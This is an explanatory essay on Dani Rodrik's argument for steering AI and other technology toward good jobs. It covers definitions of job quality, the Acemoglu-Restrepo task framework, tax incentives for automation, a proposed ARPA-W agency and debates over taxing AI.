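# Dani Rodrik on steering AI and innovation toward good jobs

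## Rodrik and the idea of a good job

Dani Rodrik is an economist and the Ford Foundation Professor of International Political Economy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Much of his earlier work is about globalization, including the books *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997) and *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), and about industrial policy, which is government action to shift an economy toward chosen activities. He also writes a monthly column for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers. His latest book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), addresses the shrinking middle class in rich countries, global poverty and climate change. According to his August 2026 CV, he has served since 2026 on a steering committee on AI, labor and the economy at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, civil society groups and academics. The other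 members include economists from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as union leaders.

Rodrik's case for steering technology, including AI, starts from a shortage of good jobs. He argues that rich economies supply too few of them, and that the shortage does damage well beyond the people who go without one. He thinks the direction of technology (which kinds companies and governments develop, as distinct from how much innovation there is) depends on incentives, values and power, and that governments should turn it toward tools that make workers more capable.

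### What counts as a good job

Rodrik gives his fullest definition of a good job in *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem* (2021), written with Stefanie Stantcheva, also an economist at Harvard. In their view, a good job provides a high enough wage, a middle-class standard of living, good benefits, "reasonable levels of personal autonomy", adequate economic security and a career ladder. They set no thresholds and do not rank the items, and they concede that the goal is "imprecise and multi-dimensional". They think governments and firms will have to work out the details in each setting and revise them as they learn.

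Rodrik has worded it differently at other times. A year earlier, Rodrik (2020), in *Reshaping Economic Strategy After COVID-19*, described stable work that supports a middle-class life by the standards of the region, with safe conditions, collective bargaining rights and rules against arbitrary dismissal. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the work itself. In Harvard's summary of a proposal on service industries, Rodrik (2022) defines a good job as one that builds workers' skills, gives them voice, discretion and autonomy, and makes them responsible for the quality of the service. Then autonomy drops out. Rodrik (2026), in *On productivism*, an essay that first appeared in 2025, lists pay that leaves room for some savings, stability, safe conditions and some career progression. Rodrik was evidently still turning the question over in November 2025, when the New York Times ran his essay *What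 Even Is a "Good" Job?*

The choice of definition can change whether a job counts as good. A warehouse might pay well above the local norm, offer health insurance and permanent contracts, and promote its floor workers, while software sets the order of every task, times each one and alerts a manager when a worker falls behind. Under the 2021 definition, this is probably not good work because it offers hardly any autonomy, though one could argue about what "reasonable" means. It meets the 2025 definition if the building is safe. Under the 2020 definition, the answer depends on whether the workers can bargain collectively and contest a dismissal.

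Rodrik himself seems to think the job is not a good one. In a podcast conversation with the economist Luigi Zingales, excerpted on the podcast-notes site StationLM, he warns that if society leaves matters to Silicon Valley and the large platform companies, it may get higher wages and still not get good jobs. That warning fits the 2021 definition but is hard to reconcile with the later one. The 2021 definition is also more useful for an argument about technology, because monitoring software can remove a worker's discretion without changing the pay, and under a definition that omits autonomy the job would be no worse.

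Ordinary workers may define a good job somewhat differently. When Rodrik and Stantcheva surveyed people in France and the United States about what makes a job good, the most common answers were a good salary, a good environment, good working conditions and family life. Autonomy was not among them, unless "environment" covers it.

The elements of a good job are at least measurable. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a survey of more than 17,000 American workers, has separate scores for pay and benefits, influence over decisions, and control over when and how the work gets done. The warehouse job would score high on the first and low on the other two. By Gallup's standard, which is not identical to Rodrik's, 41% of American workers hold a quality job. The figure is 52% among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never use it. AI may not be the cause of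 this difference, because employers probably give AI tools more often to people in better jobs.

### Where the welfare state does not reach

Rodrik and Stantcheva sort policies for reducing inequality by whose income they affect and when they act. Some act before production, on what people bring to the market, such as schooling and inherited wealth. Others act during production, on firms' decisions about hiring, investment and technology. The rest act after production, redistributing income through taxes, benefits and insurance. Rodrik had already used these three stages in a column carried by the World Economic Forum (2019), about a conference he had organized with Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund.

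Stantcheva and Rodrik (2021), in *A Policy Matrix for Inclusive Growth*, filled all nine cells of the resulting table with policies that governments already run. A selection:

| Whose income | Before production | During production | After production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Early-childhood programs, primary schools, vocational training | Minimum wage, apprenticeships, lower social security contributions for employers | Housing and child benefits, guaranteed minimum income |
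| Middle | Public universities, adult retraining | Industrial policy, on-the-job training, collective bargaining, occupational licensing, trade policy | Unemployment insurance, pensions |
| Top | Inheritance, gift and estate taxes | Antitrust policy, tax credits for research | Top income tax rates, wealth taxes, corporate taxes |

The boundaries between the categories are imprecise. Stantcheva and Rodrik put the earned income tax credit, an American top-up for low earners, after production in their chart but during production in their list of examples. The sorting still serves its purpose of drawing attention to the center cell.

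Governments already have policies in that cell. Germany's public investment bank has an arm for small and medium-sized firms, which had €17.2 billion of funding in 2018. The United States has its Small Business Administration, and both the US and the EU have trade policies. The gap is in the traditional welfare state model. When Rodrik draws the table for that model alone, he leaves the whole production column blank.

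Rodrik argues that the welfare state educates people before they start work and then insures them against individual bad luck, such as a layoff, an illness or a disability. This is enough as long as firms offer a decent job to everyone with adequate schooling. If technology and globalization have permanently reduced the number of middle-skill jobs, the problem is no longer limited to an unlucky few, and retraining only produces better-qualified applicants for the same scarce openings. Rodrik and Stantcheva cite OECD figures that show a collapse in medium-skill employment across the leading advanced economies. They add that people feel this loss acutely even in France, where overall inequality has not clearly worsened.

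According to Rodrik's slides for the 2025 book, eight of the ten occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to be largest in 2034 do not typically require a college degree. They include home health aides, cashiers and janitors, and their median pay in 2024 ranged from about $30,500 to $42,800 a year. Even if more people went to college, someone would still have to do these jobs. Rodrik doesn't see factories as a solution either, since even China has 31 million fewer manufacturing workers than in 2011. He concludes that neither education nor bringing production home will help. This goes a little too far on education, because if more schooling left fewer candidates for low-paid work, its pay ought to rise.

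The blank column also somewhat understates what actual welfare states do. Minimum wages and collective bargaining act on production, and most of Western Europe has long had both. A narrower and more defensible criticism is that governments ran growth policy and social policy separately and seldom designed their business subsidies around good jobs. Rodrik calls the alternative productivism, meaning policy that acts directly on production and jobs instead of relying on redistribution alone. He and Stantcheva would fill the center cell with a strategy covering training, industrial policy, innovation and trade.

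### Who else loses when a good job goes

Concern for workers might justify all this by itself, but Rodrik also makes the argument economists are most likely to accept. He thinks good jobs have externalities, which are costs or benefits to others that a person or firm doesn't take into account when making a decision. Pollution is the textbook example. Similarly, a company that automates a production line or moves it abroad considers its own savings but not the effects on the town.

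Rodrik's slides cite a 2021 study by Nicolai Suppa for the finding that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by the equivalent of several times the lost income, and that cash transfers cannot make up for the loss. In the extracts that StationLM prints, he says the loss "might be five or six times" the lost earnings. This is good evidence that work matters beyond the paycheck, but it is not evidence of an externality, which requires harm to people other than the worker. The evidence for those wider harms varies a lot from one harm to the next.

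Of the social harms Rodrik links to the loss of good jobs, family breakdown has the strongest evidence. He cites a 2018 study by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who compared American localities by their exposure to foreign competition in manufacturing and found that marriage declined where men's factory work disappeared. Local couples did not cause the competition, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. On drugs, Rodrik and Stantcheva cite Anne Case and Angus Deaton's 2020 book about "deaths of despair" among less-educated Americans. The pattern is real, but the easy supply of opioids may also explain part of it. On crime, Rodrik cites the sociologist William Julius Wilson, whose 1996 book describes inner-city neighborhoods after the jobs had left. Wilson's account is persuasive, but it cannot cleanly separate the effects of lost work from those of the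 neighborhoods' other problems.

The link to politics rests on more studies than any of the others. The 2020 slides list five on polarization and populist parties and two on authoritarian values, all from 2016 to 2018. They broadly find that places hit by economic shocks moved toward populist or more extreme politics. This doesn't establish how much of the populist vote the shocks account for, because a shock can tip a close district without explaining why the movement already had so many voters. Rodrik's 2021 review of the field, *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism: Economics, Culture, and the Rise of Right-Wing Populism*, considers culture as well as economics.

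The weakest part of Rodrik's argument is the claim that a lack of good jobs slows the spread of innovation. He argues that new methods spread through an economy as advanced firms hire more people, so when those firms stop creating mid-level jobs, their know-how stays inside them. He supports this with OECD data on the slow spread of advanced technology and the growing divide between leading and lagging firms. But the data would look the same if the causation ran the other way and lagging firms offered bad jobs because they had failed to adopt better methods. Rodrik himself, in *On productivism*, calls bad jobs "symptomatic" of the divide, which makes them sound more like its result than its cause.

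Most of this research is about people who lost jobs, very often in factories and very often because of trade. There is little reason to assume the same effects on marriage and voting when a warehouse worker keeps both job and pay but loses all say in how the work is done. The externality argument therefore works best for lost jobs, and when a job gets worse instead, Rodrik has to rely on what the work is worth to the person doing it.

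### Consumers first or workers first

In a column of March 12, 2026, *Consumers or Workers First?* (2026), which Social Europe also ran as *Beyond Affordability* (2026), Rodrik writes that economists since Adam Smith have judged an economy by the goods and services it makes available and how cheaply. He thinks this leaves out half of life, because people are also producers and get recognition, community and identity from their work. In his slides he borrows the philosopher Michael Sandel's phrase "contributive justice", which means that people are owed a fair chance to earn esteem by making what others need, as well as a fair share of the output.

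Rodrik is partly criticizing his own side of politics. American Democrats have organized their opposition to President Trump around affordability, and the "abundance" agenda of the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson calls for building more housing, transport and clean energy, with fewer rules to hinder construction. Rodrik's view conflicts with theirs most directly on housing. Productivity in American homebuilding has stagnated, and he accepts that safety regulations and union rules are part of the cause. Someone thinking only of buyers and renters would cut those rules. But deaths and injuries on building sites have fallen dramatically since the 1970s, and Rodrik credits the safety rules. He argues that anyone who considers the builders as well as the buyers should be more willing to give up some efficiency for safer and less precarious work.

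The column gives no figure for the efficiency lost in unbuilt homes or for the injuries avoided, so the example shows that a trade-off exists but does not settle it. Safety is also missing from the 2021 definition of a good job, although Rodrik names it in 2020 and 2025. In *On productivism* he sounds closer to Klein and Thompson, complaining that well-meaning safety and licensing rules often hold back productivity in services.

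Workers are also consumers, so lower prices help them. A cashier whose rent falls by $200 a month is $200 a month better off, even if her job stays the same. Rodrik accepts the general point in *Abundance for Workers*, his June 2025 column on Klein and Thompson's book, where he says that higher productivity brings low- and middle-income families cheaper and more plentiful goods. But he argues that the worst failure of the advanced economies is the lack of good jobs for people without a college degree, and that the people who produce abundance are the ones who need it most.

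The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because Rodrik's definition of a good job includes a middle-class standard of living, which depends on prices. In a city with very high rents, more housing could turn a bad job into a good one without the employer doing anything. But cheaper goods cannot give the warehouse worker any say over the work, and if Suppa's result about cash transfers is right, they cannot restore the standing of someone who has lost a job.

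Rodrik would prefer technology that makes workers both more productive and more autonomous, which would serve both buyers and workers. He offers team-based long-term care as an example. He admits that technology often doesn't benefit both groups. According to the March 2026 column, automated warehouses and digital platforms have raised productivity a great deal, but most of the gain has gone to companies such as Amazon and Uber. He connects this result with the distorted incentives firms face when they choose their technology.

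## The argument that the direction of technology is a choice

The claim that firms choose their technology under distorted incentives assumes that they have a choice, while much public debate assumes they don't. In *Technology for all*, a March 2020 column in The Jordan Times, Rodrik complains that people treat innovation as an outside force with its own rules, which leaves education as the only remedy for workers who fall behind. If new machines demand skills that most workers lack, he writes, innovators could also close the gap by designing machines for the existing workforce.

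Laid out step by step, his case has four premises:

1. Technology can develop in more than one direction.
2. Incentives, values and power select the direction it takes.
3. At present they select more automation than is good for society.
4. Public policy can change the selection.

Rodrik takes much of the economics from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, and from Acemoglu's frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo. Critics have mostly criticized Acemoglu, so their objections apply to Rodrik only where he relies on the same premise.

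### What a machine does to the demand for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for workers. But it also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else. Both raise the demand for workers in the tasks that people still do. Technology can also create new tasks. Whether workers end up better or worse off depends on the balance of these three effects.

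Suppose a call center pays $10 in wages for each call. A chatbot that costs $9 a call eliminates those wages but frees only $1 to spend elsewhere, while one that costs 50 cents frees $9.50. Acemoglu and Restrepo would call the $9 chatbot a so-so technology, because it displaces workers but raises productivity little. The call center's staff lose their jobs in both cases, but the $9 chatbot is a greater threat to workers as a group because it frees less money to spend on what other workers produce.

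Workers' share of national income in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, which Rodrik now cites. If technology only displaced workers, that share should have been falling ever since the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and his coauthors think new tasks explain most of the difference. More than six in ten Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But between 1981 and 2016 labor's share fell from 58% to 52% of national income, and from 74% to 46% of value added in manufacturing. New tasks kept appearing after 1980, but mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so they did little to help displaced machinists without degrees.

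### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds, only one of which is unambiguously pro-worker.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Ambiguous |
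| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine at its existing task | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Moves a task from workers to machines | A robot that installs cable | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A clip-on blood-oxygen meter | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Creates work that requires new expertise | Fiber-optic networks | Yes |

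A better tool has an ambiguous effect on the workers who use it. If electricians can wire a building in half the time, the price of wiring may fall faster than the amount of wiring grows, and then electricians earn less. Expertise-leveling is ambiguous for a different reason. The oxygen meter lets a medical technician take a reading that used to need a blood draw, a lab and a nurse or doctor, which makes the technician's work more valuable but some of the others' work less so.

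Rodrik's standard for labor-friendly technology is looser than that of Acemoglu and colleagues. He includes AI that enables nurses to perform physicians' procedures, which is expertise-leveling and which they would classify only as "ambiguous." Another of his examples, tools that help teachers tailor lessons to each student, matches one they count as pro-worker. The looser standard suits his purpose because he mainly wants good jobs for people without advanced credentials, and he considers physicians' power to keep others out of advanced tasks part of the problem. However, technology that meets his standard can still make some workers worse off.

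AI raises a harder question about the first premise, because the same general-purpose language model can coach a worker, monitor her or replace her. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion with Amazon Flex. Empowerment Companion, which a start-up built with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, gives cleaners advice and checks their finished work by camera. Flex is an app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools differ little as technology, and they attribute the difference between them to intention. They also admit that employers might eventually find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they used it the way Amazon uses Flex.

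Technology can take more than one direction, but with AI, employers often choose which one after the invention is finished. This weakens the case for relying on research funding alone. For example, a government could fund a tool to support cleaners, and managers could later use it to time them.

### Who does the choosing

Rodrik describes the political economy in his August 2020 column *Democratising innovation*. Businesses carry out most research and development in rich economies, from 60% in Singapore to 78% in South Korea, with 72% in the United States. Governments support this work heavily by funding basic science and the training of scientists, granting patents and giving tax credits for research. Yet they give little attention to the kind of technology the public gets in return. Drug companies, for example, prioritise expensive treatments for rare diseases in rich countries over vaccines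 for tropical diseases that affect millions of poor people.

US start-ups depend disproportionately on venture capital, which few people control. Rodrik cites figures from the economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda. The top 5% of venture investors raise half the capital. About two-thirds of the industry is in three regions, around San Francisco, New York and Boston, and those regions account for more than 90% of the top firms' seats on company boards. Among partners at top firms who hold at least one such seat, three-quarters went to an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford.

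These figures, which predate the AI boom, show that the investors making these choices are few and alike, but not that different investors would choose differently. Rodrik says only that it would be surprising if investors' backgrounds had no influence. That is reasonable, but an investor from Ohio would be selling to the same corporate customers, many of which want to cut their payroll. Lerner and Nanda make the modest suggestion that venture firms based in other cities might have backed very different companies.

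Businesses often object that they have no real choice, since a firm that doesn't automate will lose to one that does. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, discusses this objection in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, his review of the 2023 book *Power and Progress* by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. According to Gans, the book answers that firms in countries with stronger labor institutions have made different choices and are still globally competitive. He finds this compelling, though he disagrees with much of what the book says about AI. The comparison shows that competing firms have some choice, but not how much, and a firm with thin margins probably has less than Google.

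### Why firms might automate too much

Firms might still choose the direction of technology well, so Rodrik gives several reasons to think that they automate more than is good for society. One is that employers ignore the harm that lost jobs do to families and towns. Another, which he takes from Acemoglu, is tax. He writes in The Jordan Times that "jobs are taxed, whereas machines are subsidised."

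For example, if the tax on wages is 25% and the tax on equipment is 5%, a worker who earns $50,000 costs the firm $62,500. A machine that does the same job for $59,000 a year before tax costs it $61,950. The firm buys the machine and saves $550, even though the machine uses $9,000 more in resources and the government loses $9,550 in revenue. At these rates, a machine can cost up to 19% more than the worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax, because 1.25 divided by 1.05 is about 1.19.

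Actual American rates are probably close to this. In a 2020 paper on whether the US tax code favors automation, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo put the effective tax on labor at roughly 25% to 34%, and the tax on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. At the upper end of that range, the margin would be about 28%. But the low tax on equipment applies equally whether a hospital buys diagnostic software for its nurses or software to replace them. The bias toward automation comes from the tax on wages, which the hospital avoids only by employing fewer nurses.

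Acemoglu and colleagues add a less familiar reason, which is that automation can shift money from workers to shareholders. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their firm is very profitable and cannot easily do without them. Economists call this extra pay a rent. Managers can recapture it for shareholders by making those workers replaceable, and this may be profitable even if the new machine lowers the firm's total output. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo that firms do aim automation at high-rent tasks. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it for similar reasons.

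This should worry Rodrik in particular, because a good job, as he defines it, is likely to pay more than the worker's next best option. If firms automate to avoid this higher pay, good jobs are most at risk, and a government that raised wages without changing the incentive to automate could make the problem worse.

The companies that develop AI have built their businesses around selling automation to other companies, so they tend to keep doing it, and start-ups that build on their platforms follow. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology, common in AI research, that treats machines able to outdo people at everything as the highest goal. They add that pro-worker tools may just be less profitable. They doubt that this is the whole story but do not rule it out. They rely on anecdotal evidence for how far AI development leans toward automation today, conceding that "no authoritative estimates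 exist."

Rodrik recounts that in 2016 Elon Musk announced a fully automated factory for Tesla's Model 3, which would run faster than human workers could manage. Two years later the plant was far short of its targets, and Musk had to set up a new assembly line full of people. "Humans are underrated," he wrote on Twitter. The episode shows that a very able investor can be too keen on robots, which counts against the idea that firms automate only when it is profitable. But it is weak evidence for steering. Tesla bore much of the cost of the mistake and corrected it within about two years, with no new policy. The case for government action rests on automation that is profitable for the firm and bad for others, and Tesla's wasn't profitable for anyone. The episode also involved the robots of 2018, so we can't infer much from it about what machines can do now.

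### Is AI so-so?

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson predict that AI will bring a lot of so-so automation, because people are already good at most of what they do. Gans disagrees. He argues that a company has to reorganize itself to get much out of AI, and won't take the trouble unless the gain is large. He pointed to programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as 50% with an early coding assistant. Because coding tools have improved greatly since then, "so-so" now looks like a poor description of AI in programming, though it may still fit a bad customer-service bot.

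Rodrik can give up this claim more easily than Acemoglu can. He cites so-so technology as something that excessive automation "may" produce, and the distortions from taxes, rents and harm to third parties would all exist even if AI were highly productive. The offsetting benefit would be larger, though, because by the call-center arithmetic a highly productive AI frees a great deal of money to spend on other work. That helps workers only if there is other work that people do better or more cheaply than the AI.

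The quarrel over Acemoglu became public in August 2026, when The Economist ran an article headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". *Extraordinary Machine*, a blog post by Maia Mindel, quotes the article's complaint that *Power and Progress* plays down how much richer technological progress has made the average person since pre-industrial times. The magazine's writers also found Acemoglu's proposals on AI pessimistic and unspecific, according to Alberto Garzón in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026). Garzón defends Acemoglu but agrees that the proposals are vague.

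The point about living standards is correct, and Rodrik wouldn't deny it. But it covers two centuries, much longer than anyone's lifetime. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and the textile mills that replaced them hired mainly women and children at low pay. The weavers' great-grandchildren were richer, but that doesn't show whether a different mix of inventions could have enriched everyone sooner. The Economist mostly criticizes Acemoglu's history and his separate work on political institutions. Its criticism applies to Rodrik only insofar as he relies on the premise that the present mix of inventions is wrong.

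The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a sharper objection to that premise. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu and three co-authors find that wages grew faster in places with lower birth rates, which they attribute to firms automating because young workers were scarce. Smith points out that this explanation requires automation to raise wages, whereas Acemoglu's earlier work with Restrepo found that robots lowered them. He also says the robot paper is an outlier among studies of robots and jobs. Both findings could be true if automation does less harm where workers are scarce, but then whether there is too much of it would depend on the labor market.

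### Can governments choose better?

Governments have changed the direction of technology before, and Rodrik's example is the driverless car. In the 2000s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held competitions for autonomous vehicles because it wanted fewer battlefield casualties. DARPA credits these competitions with creating the research community behind today's driverless cars. Rodrik suggests that an agency more concerned about jobs might have pushed for something else. When he wrote, no government had a program devoted to labor-friendly technology.

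The example supports the claim that public money can influence technology. It is weaker evidence that public money can steer technology toward an intended use, since a program to protect soldiers helped produce driverless taxis. DARPA could also easily pick a winner, because anyone can see whether a vehicle finishes the course, whereas a contest for labor-friendly technology would have no such obvious test.

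Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, turns this into an objection in principle. He argues that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy around it, mainly on how much more people buy when the price falls. An official who had to certify inventions in advance would have gotten fertilizer, cash machines and the iPhone wrong. Fertilizer automates nothing on a farm, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but they also led banks to open more branches, which helped teller employment. Teller employment fell later because the iPhone, which nobody designed to replace tellers, led customers to bank by phone and stop visiting branches.

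Tadepalli and Gans are both writing about Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. Gans read their paper and, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, is unsure that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. But the difficulty applies equally to Rodrik, who also wants governments to favor some technologies over others. It is the most serious objection to steering, and he has two partial answers to it.

Rodrik can start with policies that don't require predicting which inventions will turn out well. For example, if a government taxes labor at 25% and machines at 5%, it can narrow the gap. Tadepalli accepts that changing incentives is coherent but calls it redistribution under another name. That seems wrong, at least for the tax gap, because closing it would change which machines firms buy as well as who gets the money.

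The other answer comes from Rodrik's idea of a good job, which includes autonomy. Tadepalli's examples all concern the number of jobs, which does depend on demand across the whole economy. Autonomy is easier to judge, because an inspector can visit a warehouse and see whether the software lets workers decide the order of their tasks. Such an inspection would not have saved the bank tellers' jobs, but a public funder could carry it out while a tool is in use.

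Gans raised a different worry in October 2026, when he answered questions that Acemoglu had posted about AI. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he agrees that people choose what AI systems aim at, and that those choices carry the biases of the labs. He objects to Acemoglu's remedy, which by his account is to confine AI to safe domains. Gans thinks this would stifle experiments and leave the remaining ones to a privileged few, and that the public would never have gotten today's AI under such limits. He would rather deal with harms as they appear.

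That exchange was about AI agents that break rules and had little to do with jobs. A subsidy for labor-friendly tools restricts nothing, so Gans's objection mostly doesn't apply to Rodrik. It does apply to one suggestion in the March 2020 column, where Rodrik notes that governments restrict experiments on animals and people and asks why they shouldn't do the same for technology's effects on work. Researchers usually need approval before such experiments begin. If employers needed similar approval before trying a new tool, regulators would have to make the forecast that Tadepalli says they cannot make.

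## Policies for steering innovation and creating good jobs

Rodrik's detailed proposals rely more on money, advice and negotiated promises than on official approval of new tools. Rodrik and Stantcheva propose a four-part strategy: training that employers help design, industrial and regional policy aimed at good jobs, innovation policy that favors labor-friendly technology, and international economic policy that protects labor standards at home. The parts depend on one another, because training does little in a town where no firm offers good jobs, and firms will offer fewer if each new generation of machines replaces people with mid-level skills.

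### An ARPA for workers

Rodrik and Stantcheva would start by redirecting money that governments already spend on innovation. They would add employment to the criteria for research tax credits, giving the least support to so-so technologies and the most to inventions that create tasks for low- and medium-skilled workers. They would also have officials apply a "prospective employment test" when choosing which research to fund. They write that employment plays virtually no direct role in such choices in the EU.

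In *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs* (Brookings, Hamilton Project, 2022), Rodrik proposes a new federal agency, ARPA-W, modeled on DARPA and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E. It would fund risky research and expect many projects to fail. His starting checklist favors technologies that help people with mid-level skills, widen the range of tasks they can perform, let them tailor services to customers, and raise their share of value added. His description of the agency gives no budget. When he compared DARPA and ARPA-E in 2020, ARPA-E's budget was barely a tenth of DARPA's.

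At DARPA, a program director recruited for three to five years sets goals with scientists and businesses, then agrees on milestones with each team that wins funding. The teams report every quarter, and the agency rates them green, yellow or red. It responds to a red rating with site visits and calls and, if those fail, a letter warning that the project may end. Directors also rewrite or drop milestones in a large share of projects as they learn what is possible.

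This would work well for part of ARPA-W's job. Suppose a team is building a tool that lets home-care aides assess wounds. A director can check within months whether the tool detects infections as reliably as a nurse does. Finding out whether aides end up with better jobs takes years, and the outcome depends on their employers. Rodrik concedes that nobody has yet developed the right targets, and he quotes Acemoglu's suggestion to watch labor's share of value added, which automation lowers and new tasks raise. But Acemoglu also says the guidelines must be in place before the research starts, and labor's share changes only after firms have adopted the technology, so the measure could improve the agency's second round of grants more than its first.

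Rodrik would therefore add institutions between ARPA-W and local employers, such as demonstration projects and technology advisers, to help firms adopt the new tools and report back on the results. These institutions get less attention than the agency, but they may matter more for AI, since employers can use the same model in very different ways.

Critics at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, think governments should stay out of such choices. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues, much as Tadepalli does, that officials lack the knowledge to make them. It gives the example of GPS, which replaced map-reading but helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. This is a poor example to use against Rodrik, because he would not call many of the jobs GPS helped create good. Acemoglu and colleagues report in their Hamilton Project paper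 (2026) that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average.

AEI also asks which market failure the government would be fixing, and sees none in AI as clear as pollution. It is criticizing the proposal by Acemoglu and colleagues, but Rodrik could answer that good jobs have externalities of the same form as pollution. AEI would rather invest in education, competition and safety nets. Education and safety nets belong to the welfare state, which Rodrik considers insufficient. On March 31 AEI ran another post, *New Work in the Age of AI Doesn't Need a Government Planner*, by James Pethokoukis. According to the MIT Stone Center (2026), this post draws on new research by David Autor, who co-wrote the proposal AEI had criticized four weeks earlier.

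### What the US government funds now

In 2020, Rodrik said that no government had a program devoted to labor-friendly technology. He was nearly right, though the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was already running *Future of Work at the Human-Technology Frontier*, which supported research on partnerships between workers and machines. For 2023, the program planned to spend $30 million on up to 25 projects, none above $2 million. It funded basic research, and economic competitiveness was among its aims. *The Future of Worker Enhancement*, an article that draws on the program's grant abstracts, suggests that competitiveness may have taken priority over workers. The program ended in 2023, and NSF now lists it as archived, with no obvious successor. Rodrik's statement is probably more accurate for the United States in late 2026 than it was in 2020.

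Newer federal money goes to training people to use AI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration (EDA 2026) announced about $25 million for such training, which its *AI Upskill Accelerator Pilot Program* gives to partnerships within an industry. The Labor Department has added AI to several of its training grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*. Rodrik and Stantcheva would welcome the partnerships. But the grants help workers adjust to the technology without changing the technology itself, and Rodrik has criticized this one-sided remedy since 2020.

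The government can also influence technology as an employer. The US Patent and Trademark Office worked with the contractor Accenture on an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one under review. By June 2024, almost 80% of patent examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided examiners spend the time they save on harder judgments. A public employer can make sure they do, but a research agency has no such control over the firms that later buy its inventions.

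### Would a tax on AI help?

Rodrik and Stantcheva also want governments to check whether their tax systems encourage too much automation. One could go further and tax AI itself, but Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, find that this can backfire when AI companies have market power. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses.)

They begin with a standard formula for a monopolist's most profitable price:

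(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. If a unit of AI work costs $10 to supply and ε is 2, the company charges $20. A $2 tax raises its cost to $12 and its price to $24, so customers pay $4 more. In a competitive market, the price would start near $10, and a small tax would deter only buyers who valued the AI at barely more than its cost. Under monopoly, every buyer deterred by the tax valued the AI at $20 or more, although it cost only $10 to supply. The monopoly price already protects workers to some extent, because fewer employers can afford to replace them with AI.

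Lehr and Restrepo then ask what a company with a social conscience should charge. They replace the 1 on the right of the formula with a number M, which falls if the company cares about efficiency and rises if it wants to avoid disrupting the labor market. At M = 0.5, the $20 price falls to $13.33. They apply the formula to 525 occupations, assuming that AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. In every occupation, the efficiency gains outweigh concerns about who loses. A company that cares mostly about stability should still charge more than the profit-maximizing price at first, while workers adjust.

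Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that the result weakens as more companies compete to sell AI. They also treat the harm from disruption as a penalty on falling wages, while Rodrik thinks much of that harm affects people other than the worker.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about taxes by looking at the firms that buy AI. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker's lost spending reduces every firm's sales. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes, so they all automate more than they would if they decided together. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more productive, and a tax corrects it. In another model, from *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

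An economy could easily have few sellers of AI and many buyers, and a tax on AI would then reduce one distortion and worsen the other. Rodrik can avoid this problem, because a government can also narrow the gap between taxes on workers and machines by cutting the tax on wages. That doesn't make AI more expensive, though the government has to raise the lost revenue elsewhere.

### Services in exchange for jobs

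The textbook remedy for a good-job externality is a subsidy equal to the benefit that others get from the job. Rodrik cites an estimate by Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers that each person out of work costs others 21% to 36% of a low-income worker's wage. For a $30,000 job, the subsidy would be about $6,300 to $10,800 a year, or somewhat less after accounting for the harm done by the taxes that fund it.

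Rodrik thinks governments know too little to rely on subsidies for good jobs. They can't predict how many jobs firms would create in response, or even say what a good job is in a given place. He borrows Martin Weitzman's 1974 argument about pollution that the government should set the quantity rather than the price if falling short of a goal does more damage than overpaying to reach it. For jobs, that means employment targets. But officials don't know the right number of jobs either, so Rodrik wants targets that both governments and firms can revise.

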